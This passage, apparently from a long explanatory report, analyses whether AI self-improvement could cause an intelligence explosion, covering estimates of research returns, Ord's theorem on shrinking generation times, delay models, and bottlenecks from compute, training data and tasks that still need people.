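In both worked cases, after ten doublings, the AI workforce is 1,024 times its original size and research is 32 times harder. When r is 1.5, the larger workforce does 181 times as much useful research, after allowing for duplication, so software improves 5.7 times as fast as at the start. The growth rate per researcher still falls 181-fold, ten times as much as in the chip industry. When r is 0.8, the workforce does only 16 times as much useful research, so software improves half as fast as at the start.

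The history of chips suggests a high r. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort gave about five doublings of output. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of r for the price of computing power, about 7 over the long run and 5 for recent AI chips. These figures are too high to apply directly to an AI workforce, because much of the effort consisted of expensive equipment and experiments. But they show that r can exceed 1 even when productivity falls eighteen-fold.

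Drug and crop research lack this feedback loop. A new medicine does not increase the capacity of the laboratory that discovered it, so nothing offsets the growing difficulty of finding the next one. AI software is different if better software can do the work of additional researchers, which is the premise of the intelligence explosion argument.

Thorstad grants that early research often has constant or rising returns, and he does not claim that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible. He demands evidence that high returns would last through many rounds of self-improvement. The equation cannot provide this evidence because it holds λ and β constant, but researchers can use it to express his challenge as a number they can try to estimate.

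### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Their best case is computer vision, the field that teaches machines to recognise images. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train such a system to a fixed standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers involving both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

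Central estimates of r in other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve problems in formal logic. Eth and Davidson consider these less relevant to leading AI systems. They also made a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%, which suggests an r of around 4. They advise particular caution about this figure.

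Eth and Davidson then argue that the estimates leave out two kinds of progress. Developers improve models after pre-training, by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, and new models can do things that older ones could not, however much compute they used. They think each omission could plausibly double r, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. This range depends heavily on judgement. If the count of researchers also leaves out the people who made the missing improvements, adding the improvements without those people inflates r. Eth and Davidson put the probability of accelerating progress at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and society does not intervene.

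### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates λ and β for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field. They had only an average growth rate for software progress, so they assumed steady progress. They started from deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β and used Bayesian statistics to find which values fit the data.

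Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval, for language models, lies entirely above 1, and its lower bound is barely higher than 1.

Chan and colleagues used these results to estimate how fast progress might accelerate. They averaged the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

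This timetable is less certain than the estimate of r it is based on. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress 2.6 times, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to measure λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, not just their ratio. If λ is 0.75 and r stays the same, progress still accelerates, but the tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, which gives society an extra year to react.

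Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Software efficiency was roughly tripling each year, while OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. They estimated from OpenAI's budget that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. Combining the two inputs in those proportions gives an r just under 1.

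Compute matters even more if it stops growing. In a standard model where extra labour can partly replace compute, Ho and Whitfill find that holding compute constant cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all their central estimates below 1. Researchers disagree about how far labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting answers from two versions of their model.

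### How far to trust the estimates

Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from elsewhere. For example, Ho and Whitfill note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Counting all relevant research could raise the estimate of r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. The same progress would then have taken fewer doublings of effort.

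Chan and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. Attributing gains from more compute to researchers makes the estimate of r too high. The same problem affects Eth and Davidson's figures. The two sets of estimates also share data sources and a period in which labour and compute grew together, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

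The equation may also fail at the speed of an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested it on economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an AI workforce could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not do this in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others.

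Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments rather than further analysis of old data. A company could randomly assign its researchers different amounts of compute and compare how much each group improves the software. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The most informative tests would require training runs at the largest scale, which only a few companies can afford.

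Current evidence makes it plausible that r was above 1 in the past, when developers added people and chips together. The argument for a software-driven explosion requires r to stay above 1 when AI labour multiplies and compute stays fixed, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

All these calculations treat better software as an increase in the number of researchers. The substitution L = C × A is exact if A measures how efficiently a system runs, but most of the data measure how efficiently developers can train one. The two may rise together. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI study of image recognition in which running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. Developers can also use a gain in training efficiency to build a more capable system, but nobody knows how many extra researchers such a system would equal.

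Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would have little effect on the world. They say it is unclear whether one researcher who is twice as intelligent is worth two ordinary ones. If greater intelligence is worth far more than greater numbers, the true r could be higher than the estimates. If A has to measure intelligence itself, r could be lower, because intelligence has probably grown more slowly than efficiency.

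Thorstad's point about linear gains applies if each doubling of training efficiency adds a fixed amount to what the AI workforce can do, instead of doubling it. The workforce then grows only with the logarithm of A, and its growth eventually falls behind the rising difficulty of research for any β above zero. The feedback loop is much stronger if developers use the gains to run more copies.

Tadepalli's model separates the returns to AI quantity from the returns to AI ability. Efficiency returns measure how much research AI gains from a larger workforce, and capability returns measure how quickly better AI takes over the tasks that only humans can do. Sustained acceleration requires both to exceed 1. Even a precise estimate of r from efficiency data would therefore not measure capability returns.

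## How short each cycle of improvement can become

Even if returns are high enough for progress to accelerate, each improvement takes time to have an effect, and the growth equation leaves out this delay. A company has to train the better system, test it and put it to work, or wait for a factory that can make the better chip. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the length of one full cycle, from one system to the better one it helps to build. In the earliest timetables for an explosion, the generation time in effect shrinks to zero.

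### Timetables that end in infinity

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the price of computing power, which then halved about every four years. He assumed that the price falls at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists at work. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, it would halve every two years. The same budget would then buy still more artificial scientists, who would push the price down faster again. He wrote this as two equations:

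dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = m × c

In this model, the price of computing power halves every four years when the combined community of humans and AIs is at its starting size. If a year's spending on AI at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community, the size of the combined community reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, so even a very small budget only delays the date.

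Solomonoff guessed that by about 2025, $100 million would buy as much computing power as 10,000 human brains. With spending of $10 million a year from then on, his equations reached infinity about 11 years later. He didn't expect literally infinite growth, because such an infinity usually means the equations no longer apply. But he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

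A simpler version comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. Computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the designers experience time. If the designers are AI systems running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Ord uses the same figures to illustrate Solomonoff's idea, although they don't appear in Solomonoff's paper. Yudkowsky later marked his essay obsolete.

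Both timetables assume that computers never become harder to improve. They also assume that faster designers speed up every part of the work, but a chip factory does not finish a batch in half the time because its engineers think twice as fast. Suppose that three months of the original two-year cycle are work that faster thinking cannot shorten. The first doubling still takes 24 months, the next takes 13.5 and the one after that 8.25. The cycles shrink towards three months instead of zero, so speed never becomes infinite. After four years, when speed would be infinite in Yudkowsky's series, it has risen only eightfold, but after ten years it has risen about 67 million-fold.

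In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how strong the feedback between knowledge and computing power must be for growth to become infinite. He assumed that computers produce new knowledge at a rate set by their total power. If that power rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because knowledge both improves each computer and increases the number of computers, knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time.

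In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec found only a thin band of growth laws that accelerate without reaching infinity in finite time. When x grows at a rate proportional to x^1.01, it still reaches infinity, just later. When the rate is proportional to x(1 + ln x), x grows doubly exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially, but it stays finite at every date. If the factor in brackets is squared, x again reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares such infinities with those in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying without discrediting it elsewhere.

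### Ord's theorem

Ord replaces the smooth curves of these models with a series of steps. A microphone near its own loudspeaker produces the same pattern, because the volume jumps each time the louder sound gets back to the microphone. Those steps are too short to notice, but a step in AI development may last months or years.

Let A₀ be the starting capability, Aₙ the capability after n cycles, and Tₙ the time that the nth cycle takes. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

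1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
2. (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + … grows beyond every finite level.

He calls the two the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. The first is named after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.

Capability passes every level by some finite date exactly when both conditions hold. If the first fails, the total length of the cycles is infinite, so only finitely many finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. If the second fails, capability never gets past some fixed level, however many cycles there are. If both hold, then for any level, some cycle takes capability past it, and that cycle ends before the finite total time has elapsed. Capability therefore passes every level within that time.

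An endless series of improvement cycles can fit into a finite time only if the cycles shorten quickly enough. If the nth cycle lasts 1/n years, the cycle length falls towards zero but the total time grows without limit. If it lasts 1/2^n years, the total never exceeds one year.

| Cycles completed | Total years if the nth cycle lasts 1/n years | Total years if it lasts 1/2^n years |
|---|---|---|
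| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | just under 1 |

Infinitely many cycles can fit into a year only if they become extremely short. The 25th lasts less than a second if the nth cycle takes 1/2^n years, compared with about 15 days if it takes 1/n years.

If a system's cycles shrink too slowly, it can't reach infinite capability in finite time, however much it improves in each cycle. Ord imagines a system whose capability A is multiplied by 2^A in every cycle. If its nth cycle lasts 1/n years, it never reaches infinity. A system that only adds 1/n to its capability in the nth cycle does reach infinity if that cycle lasts 1/n^1.01 years. Yet the first system is far more explosive in any ordinary sense. Starting from a capability of 1, it reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second gains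 only about 100 units in its first 64 years and reaches infinity after about a century.

### Enormous growth that stays finite

In the growth equation, growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time. Rising growth rates do not imply this in general, and Ord gives a simple counterexample. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, in which the monthly percentage stays the same. If the pattern continued, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and about 80 million times after two. It would still be finite at every date, because only finitely many months would have passed. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the growth law, since both conditions in his theorem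 concern infinitely many cycles.

Falling doubling times do not show that cycles are getting shorter either. If capability A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting from 1 and with time in years, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the same rule applies only once a year, so that each cycle adds A² to A, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. It doubles every 2.2 months on average in the fourth year and every 1.1 months in the fifth. The doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays at a year, and capability never becomes infinite.

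Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay to the growth equation. The AI workforce runs on software from a fixed time ago, because new software takes that long to deploy. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, stops the equation from reaching infinity. If r is above 1, the logarithm of software quality eventually grows by a factor of r in each delay period. For illustration, they combine a three-month delay with an r of 1.386, from the central estimates of Chan and colleagues. The logarithm then doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times as good as at the start would be a million times as good 6.4 months later, and a trillion times as good 6.4 months after that. The proof does not cover systems in which some improvements also help immediately, but it is hard to think of a real improvement that would.

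### From seconds to decades

Ord gives rough lengths for some of the cycles that could contribute to self-improvement:

- seconds, when an AI system redesigns its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work
- months, when it helps to design a better way of pre-training the next model
- decades, when it helps to invent a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips

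The shortest cycles will probably stop producing gains first. A better scaffold can make a model more effective, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that repeatedly redesigning the scaffold would lead to an explosion if the model itself stays the same.

Developers can save more time by shortening training runs. A more efficient method finishes the same run sooner, and Eth and Davidson have considered AI systems that shorten training a little with every generation. Ord expects this to stop at some minimum length. Developers may instead use the efficiency gain to train a more capable model in the original three months. AI systems can also write code and analyse results faster than people, which shortens the work between runs and makes the run itself a larger share of the cycle.

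Chipmaking is the hardest to speed up. AI could produce better chip designs for existing factories fairly soon, but a new manufacturing method needs new machines, which people or robots have to build, install and adjust. A large workforce of fast-thinking AI engineers would shorten this work, but it would still take much longer than editing a scaffold.

All these lengths are illustrative, since nobody has published systematic measurements. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the part of post-training in which models learn from automatically checked answers.

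### After the cycles stop shrinking

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, and he describes how an explosion might unfold if there is one. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles shorten and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the cycles approach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and levels off.

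The steep but steady phase depends on each cycle multiplying capability by the same factor. If each cycle adds the same amount instead, capability rises in a straight line. If a growing AI workforce makes the factor larger with every cycle, as in the delayed equation of Li and colleagues, growth keeps accelerating even after the cycles stop shrinking. In all these cases, a minimum cycle length prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time, but it limits growth to an exponential only if the factor stops rising. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, which are uncertain, and Ord's theorem does not reduce that uncertainty.

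In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he warns in his paper that something far short of an explosion would still be dangerous. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, the growth curve would keep its shape, but the world would go through a decade of progress every year.

### Delay and self-sustaining improvement

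A long delay might seem to prevent improvement from sustaining itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds that it only limits the speed. His model follows a small extra gain in AI's research ability to see whether it leads to a larger or a smaller gain in the next cycle. The outcome depends on a ratio that he calls the recursive reproduction number:

R_AI = χ × a / σ

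The recursive gain, a, measures how strongly improvements in AI raise the productivity of later research. The fraction χ (chi) is the share of this benefit that reaches the next system after testing, approval and other steps. The hardness σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if the ratio R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The ratio does not include the delay or the overall pace of research, so in the basic model, a company that doubles its research budget makes faster progress without coming any closer to self-sustaining improvement.

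However fast research becomes, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R_AI in each delay period. With an R_AI of 1.5 and a six-month delay, for example, it can grow by at most 50% every six months. Only a shorter delay or a higher R_AI can raise this limit. In Fermi's reactor, k similarly determined whether the chain reaction grew, and the delayed neutrons kept that growth slow.

Burtsev's speed limit matches the long-run growth that Li and colleagues derive, but this only weakly corroborates either result because the two models share an equation. If a and σ are constant and no benefit is lost along the way, Burtsev's equation becomes Li and colleagues' delayed growth equation, and R_AI equals r.

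Burtsev also simulated several futures with a six-month delay. He set the pace of ordinary research so that, without any feedback, human-level AI would arrive after 24 years, broadly in line with recent expert surveys, and far more capable AI 72 years later. With the strongest feedback he tried, the first milestone arrives after 4.5 years and the second less than six months after that. Discoveries made between the two milestones have no time to feed back, so the speed of this transition comes entirely from earlier improvements that are still taking effect. A transition can therefore be fast even when each cycle is long. No one has measured the strength of the feedback, so Burtsev had to assume it in each simulation, and the simulated amplification always ends as progress becomes harder near a fixed frontier.

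Developers can also sustain one another's improvement. Suppose each of two companies turns a gain of 1 into a later gain of 0.8 for itself and, through published research or shared tools, 0.3 for the other. Each company's gains would fade if it worked alone, but with the other's contribution it gets 0.8 plus 0.3, or 1.1, for every 1 it gained before, so the gains grow.

Burtsev warns that improvement which has only just become self-sustaining looks like ordinary acceleration. Li and colleagues estimate how long an ideal observer would need to distinguish accelerating from steady progress, using a version of their model that has no delay and in which improvements arrive at random times. If each improvement makes software 1% better, the observer needs about 6.6 months, which leaves ten months on average before the model reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles the software's quality, the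 observer needs to see nine improvements, which takes about 17 months and leaves less than two months.

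## Computing power, data and tasks that resist automation

A large, fast AI workforce still needs chips to test its ideas, data to train the next system, and people to do whatever it cannot. A shortage of any of these could slow every step by the same proportion, which is equivalent to a smaller δ in the growth equation. Progress would be slower but would still accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1. A more serious shortage would limit how much useful research the workforce can do, however large it becomes. Progress would then stop accelerating, and the growth rate would fall as ideas got harder to find.

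### Replacing chips with researchers

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models and comparing the results. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but no extra chips, each would have a hundredth of the compute. They could make up for some of the loss by planning experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. A standard formula combines compute, C, and labour, L, into research effort, F:

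F = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1−ρ), where ρ is the Greek letter rho, and the halves give compute and labour equal weight. Suppose C and L both start at 1, so F is also 1, and labour then grows to 100. If ρ is −0.2, L^ρ falls to 0.398. Its average with 1 is 0.699, and raising that to the power of −5 gives about 6. A hundred times the labour therefore yields only about six times the research effort. Even unlimited labour would yield no more than 32 times the research effort, because L^ρ cannot fall below zero.

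| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 35 | none |

Any elasticity below 1 produces a ceiling. If the elasticity is above 1, an AI workforce can keep accelerating on fixed chips as long as r is above 1, as in the growth equation. If the elasticity is exactly 1, continued acceleration requires r multiplied by labour's share of research to exceed 1, so with equal weights r would have to be above 2.

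### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If the lower relative price caused that increase, compute and labour can easily replace each other, and the 27 yearly observations give an elasticity of 2.58.

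The companies may instead have had no choice, because larger models needed larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts experiments close in size to the largest models. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute itself got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on experiments, probably because hiring more researchers was not a good substitute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that even a hundred times as many researchers would make no extra progress without more compute.

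With an elasticity below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Whether an explosion is possible therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Experiments a thousandth the size of those models would still have to grow with them if that fraction stayed the same. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small trials, the same chips would support more and more useful experiments.

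The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The first version is also unreliable. When they calculated compute prices differently, its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which implies a ceiling, though a high one (about 325 times with equal weights). Anthropic has begun to disclose how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but a reliable estimate would need several years of figures from several companies.

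Other critics have applied elasticities from manufacturing to AI research. A typical value of 0.7 would limit research to about six times its present speed. Tom Davidson, who estimated r with Eth, answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He notes that manufacturing studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an AI workforce could change it by orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become more intelligent and faster too. Davidson adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. If algorithmic progress required such experiments, it should have slowed, but it did not.

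The last point is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but not against one of 0.8. Davidson's best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and he thinks the choice within that range matters little until the AI workforce is more than a thousand times the human one. Under the formula it seems to matter sooner, because a thousand times the labour raises research effort 32-fold if ρ is 0 but only about tenfold if ρ is −0.2. Davidson put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%.

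### Small training runs and large research budgets

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. Anthropic has clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

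These points are consistent because the count includes the compute used to train a model but not the compute used in experiments to work out how to train it. A company can use enormous amounts of compute to find a training method that needs little. Smaller final runs reduce the compute needed for near-frontier experiments, which would ease the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version. But Kaplan's account covers years in which developers kept adding chips, so we can't tell from it how fast algorithms would improve without more chips.

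Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how algorithms that work best at large scale can inflate estimates of r. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new ones appear 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had stayed at 10^25 operations, the new algorithms would have produced a weaker model, which the old ones could match with 2.5 × 10^25. The gain at fixed compute is therefore only 2.5-fold. Because r compares growth rates, these gains should be compared by their logarithms. The logarithm of 2.5 is about three-quarters that of 3.3, so an r of 1.4 would fall to about 1.07.

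Davidson expects the correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. Two months earlier, he had written that if fixed compute halved the pace of algorithmic progress, r would halve too, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. His argument for a small correction applies best to the companies' internal figures, since published estimates of r cover periods of up to a decade.

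### Answers that a machine can check

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have found a partial substitute in mathematics and programming, where a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. AlphaZero learned in a similar way and mastered chess in four hours, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

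The method depends on quick and reliable answers. If a check takes ten seconds, a single copy can make more than three million attempts in a year, each informed by the one before. But a researcher testing whether a new wheat variety resists drought has to wait for a growing season. Running a thousand field trials at once gives more information per season, but nobody can use the results to plan a better trial until the season is over. Much of biology is similarly slow, and its results are often noisy.

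Models cannot rely only on checking their own work. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes studies in which models revised their answers without outside evidence and sometimes made them worse. It helped to give the models reliable information about where the errors were. Some newer systems invent their own exercises and check them by running code. This removes the need for human examples, but it works only for exercises that code can check.

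AI research is mostly on the favourable side of this divide, because much of it has a clear score. However, each test uses chips, so practice leaves less compute for other experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as improving scores in AI research, from broad ones that matter across the economy. AI systems could accelerate in the narrow capabilities but not the broad ones. An explosion might therefore produce machines that surpass everyone at algorithms but still have to wait for results in medicine, which would fall short of Good's ultra-intelligent machine.

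### Learning what no human has written

Even in AI research, systems would eventually run out of better human work to learn from, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson. Developers currently improve their data by collecting the best human work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Once AI systems surpass the best experts, they have to spend time and compute producing better examples themselves.

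The second problem is that little has been written about a new method when it first appears. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, far more than a person would need. If AI researchers invent a replacement, the next model will have only a few papers about it to learn from, and may at first be worse at using the new method than the old one. Developers can have AI systems write thousands of worked examples, but that takes effort that would otherwise go into further discoveries.

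Davidson argues that these two problems would slow an explosion without stopping it. If every step takes 50% longer, steps that were getting shorter still get shorter. He would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of an explosion.

This works only if the handicap stays the same from step to step. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency would otherwise take 10% less time than the last, but the growing distance from human knowledge makes each one take 15% longer. Since 0.9 × 1.15 is 1.035, each doubling would take 3.5% longer than the last, and progress would slow. Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, and AI may get better at learning from few examples. But nobody has measured how the difficulty of making good training data changes once a system is beyond human level.

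Davidson expects AI researchers to design a method that lets AI learn ordinary jobs from no more experience than a person needs. AlphaZero used one learning method to master both chess and Go, though a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Davidson calculates that if a thousand people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI could learn from more than 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share these records, which often contain the knowledge that sets them apart from competitors. Work that nobody yet knows how to do, such as curing a particular disease, offers no successful examples to record.

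### When one task in ten still needs people

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can take over 90% of the work. If the AI works ten times as fast as people, its share takes 9 days instead of 90. The other 10 days of work are still done by people, so the project takes 19 days and is 5.3 times as fast. An AI that works a hundred times as fast brings the total to 10.9 days. Even if the AI takes no time, the human work still takes 10 days, so the project is only ten times as fast, the same limit as in Thorstad's example of an algorithm.

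| Share of work AI can do | Overall gain if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall gain if AI is 100 times as fast | Limit if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Improving only one of the two factors soon stops helping. An AI that works ten times as fast as people can make the project at most ten times as fast, even if it does everything. The same arithmetic already applies to coding tools. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast at one company but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one of several inputs.

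### More efficient or more capable

Tadepalli's growth model is based on a similar distinction between capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. If an AI system gets better at a task it could already do, that counts as a gain in efficiency.

If only efficiency rises, people can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, but unlimited AI labour still multiplies research by at most

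(share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1−e))

Here e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a human share of 10%, the limit is strictly ten only if the work needs every task in fixed proportions, so that no task can make up for another and e is 0. Tadepalli's central value for e is 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370. For example, a company with too few people to choose among experiments might compensate by running many more of them.

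If only AI capability rises, the fixed stock of chips limits research output. For example, a company might have 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 100 more. AI that can do more kinds of task helps the company use this labour well, but total research can never exceed the work of 200 people.

For both returns to exceed 1, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both AI's efficiency and the limit set by human tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates are that each doubling makes AI 2.1 times as efficient and raises the limit 11-fold. The efficiency returns are therefore 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), barely above the threshold, and the capability returns are 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth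 with the fastest.

The high figure for capability relies on a bold assumption. Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with the range of task lengths in METR's tests and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

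Tadepalli treats longer tasks as harder and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. But some short tasks are hard for AI. A researcher can compare two proposals in minutes, while the best model tested by Baig and colleagues did barely better than guessing. If AI's judgement of this kind improves more slowly than its time horizon, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates. Even if both conditions were clearly met, compute for experiments could still be a bottleneck.

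### Outrunning the bottleneck

The tenfold limit applies only while people still have to do 10% of the work. If their share falls to 1%, the limit rises to a hundredfold, and at 0.1% to a thousandfold. In Tadepalli's model, some human work always remains, but progress can accelerate indefinitely if the human share shrinks quickly enough and efficiency keeps up. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result for a model in which AI automates research on both software and hardware.

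The reply fails if even one indispensable task resists automation. Suppose people have to approve each major training run, and approval accounts for 1% of the time research took before automation. If approval never gets quicker, research can't become more than a hundred times as fast, no matter how quickly AI does everything else. A hundredfold speed-up would still compress decades into months, so the bottleneck might stop the acceleration too late to make much difference to society. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

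Cunningham and colleagues combine these frictions by multiplying the effects along the feedback loop. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up algorithm research by 1.2%. The loop then contributes 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6. They add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is 1 − β in the growth equation. If β is 0.5, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates because the total is above 1. If a shortage of chips or human judgement cuts the 1.2 to 0.8, the total falls to 0.9, and progress slows. A bottleneck that weakens one link in the loop can therefore end the acceleration long before it stops research.

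Using the limited data available, they calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%. This estimate has been rising recently and depends on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI.

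## How much AI research AI already does

Most measurements of AI's contribution to AI research come from AI developers, because they use their newest models internally first. They have tracked code, completed tasks, running time and money. None of these figures directly measures how much AI's help speeds up AI progress, so researchers have also begun to examine the resulting models.

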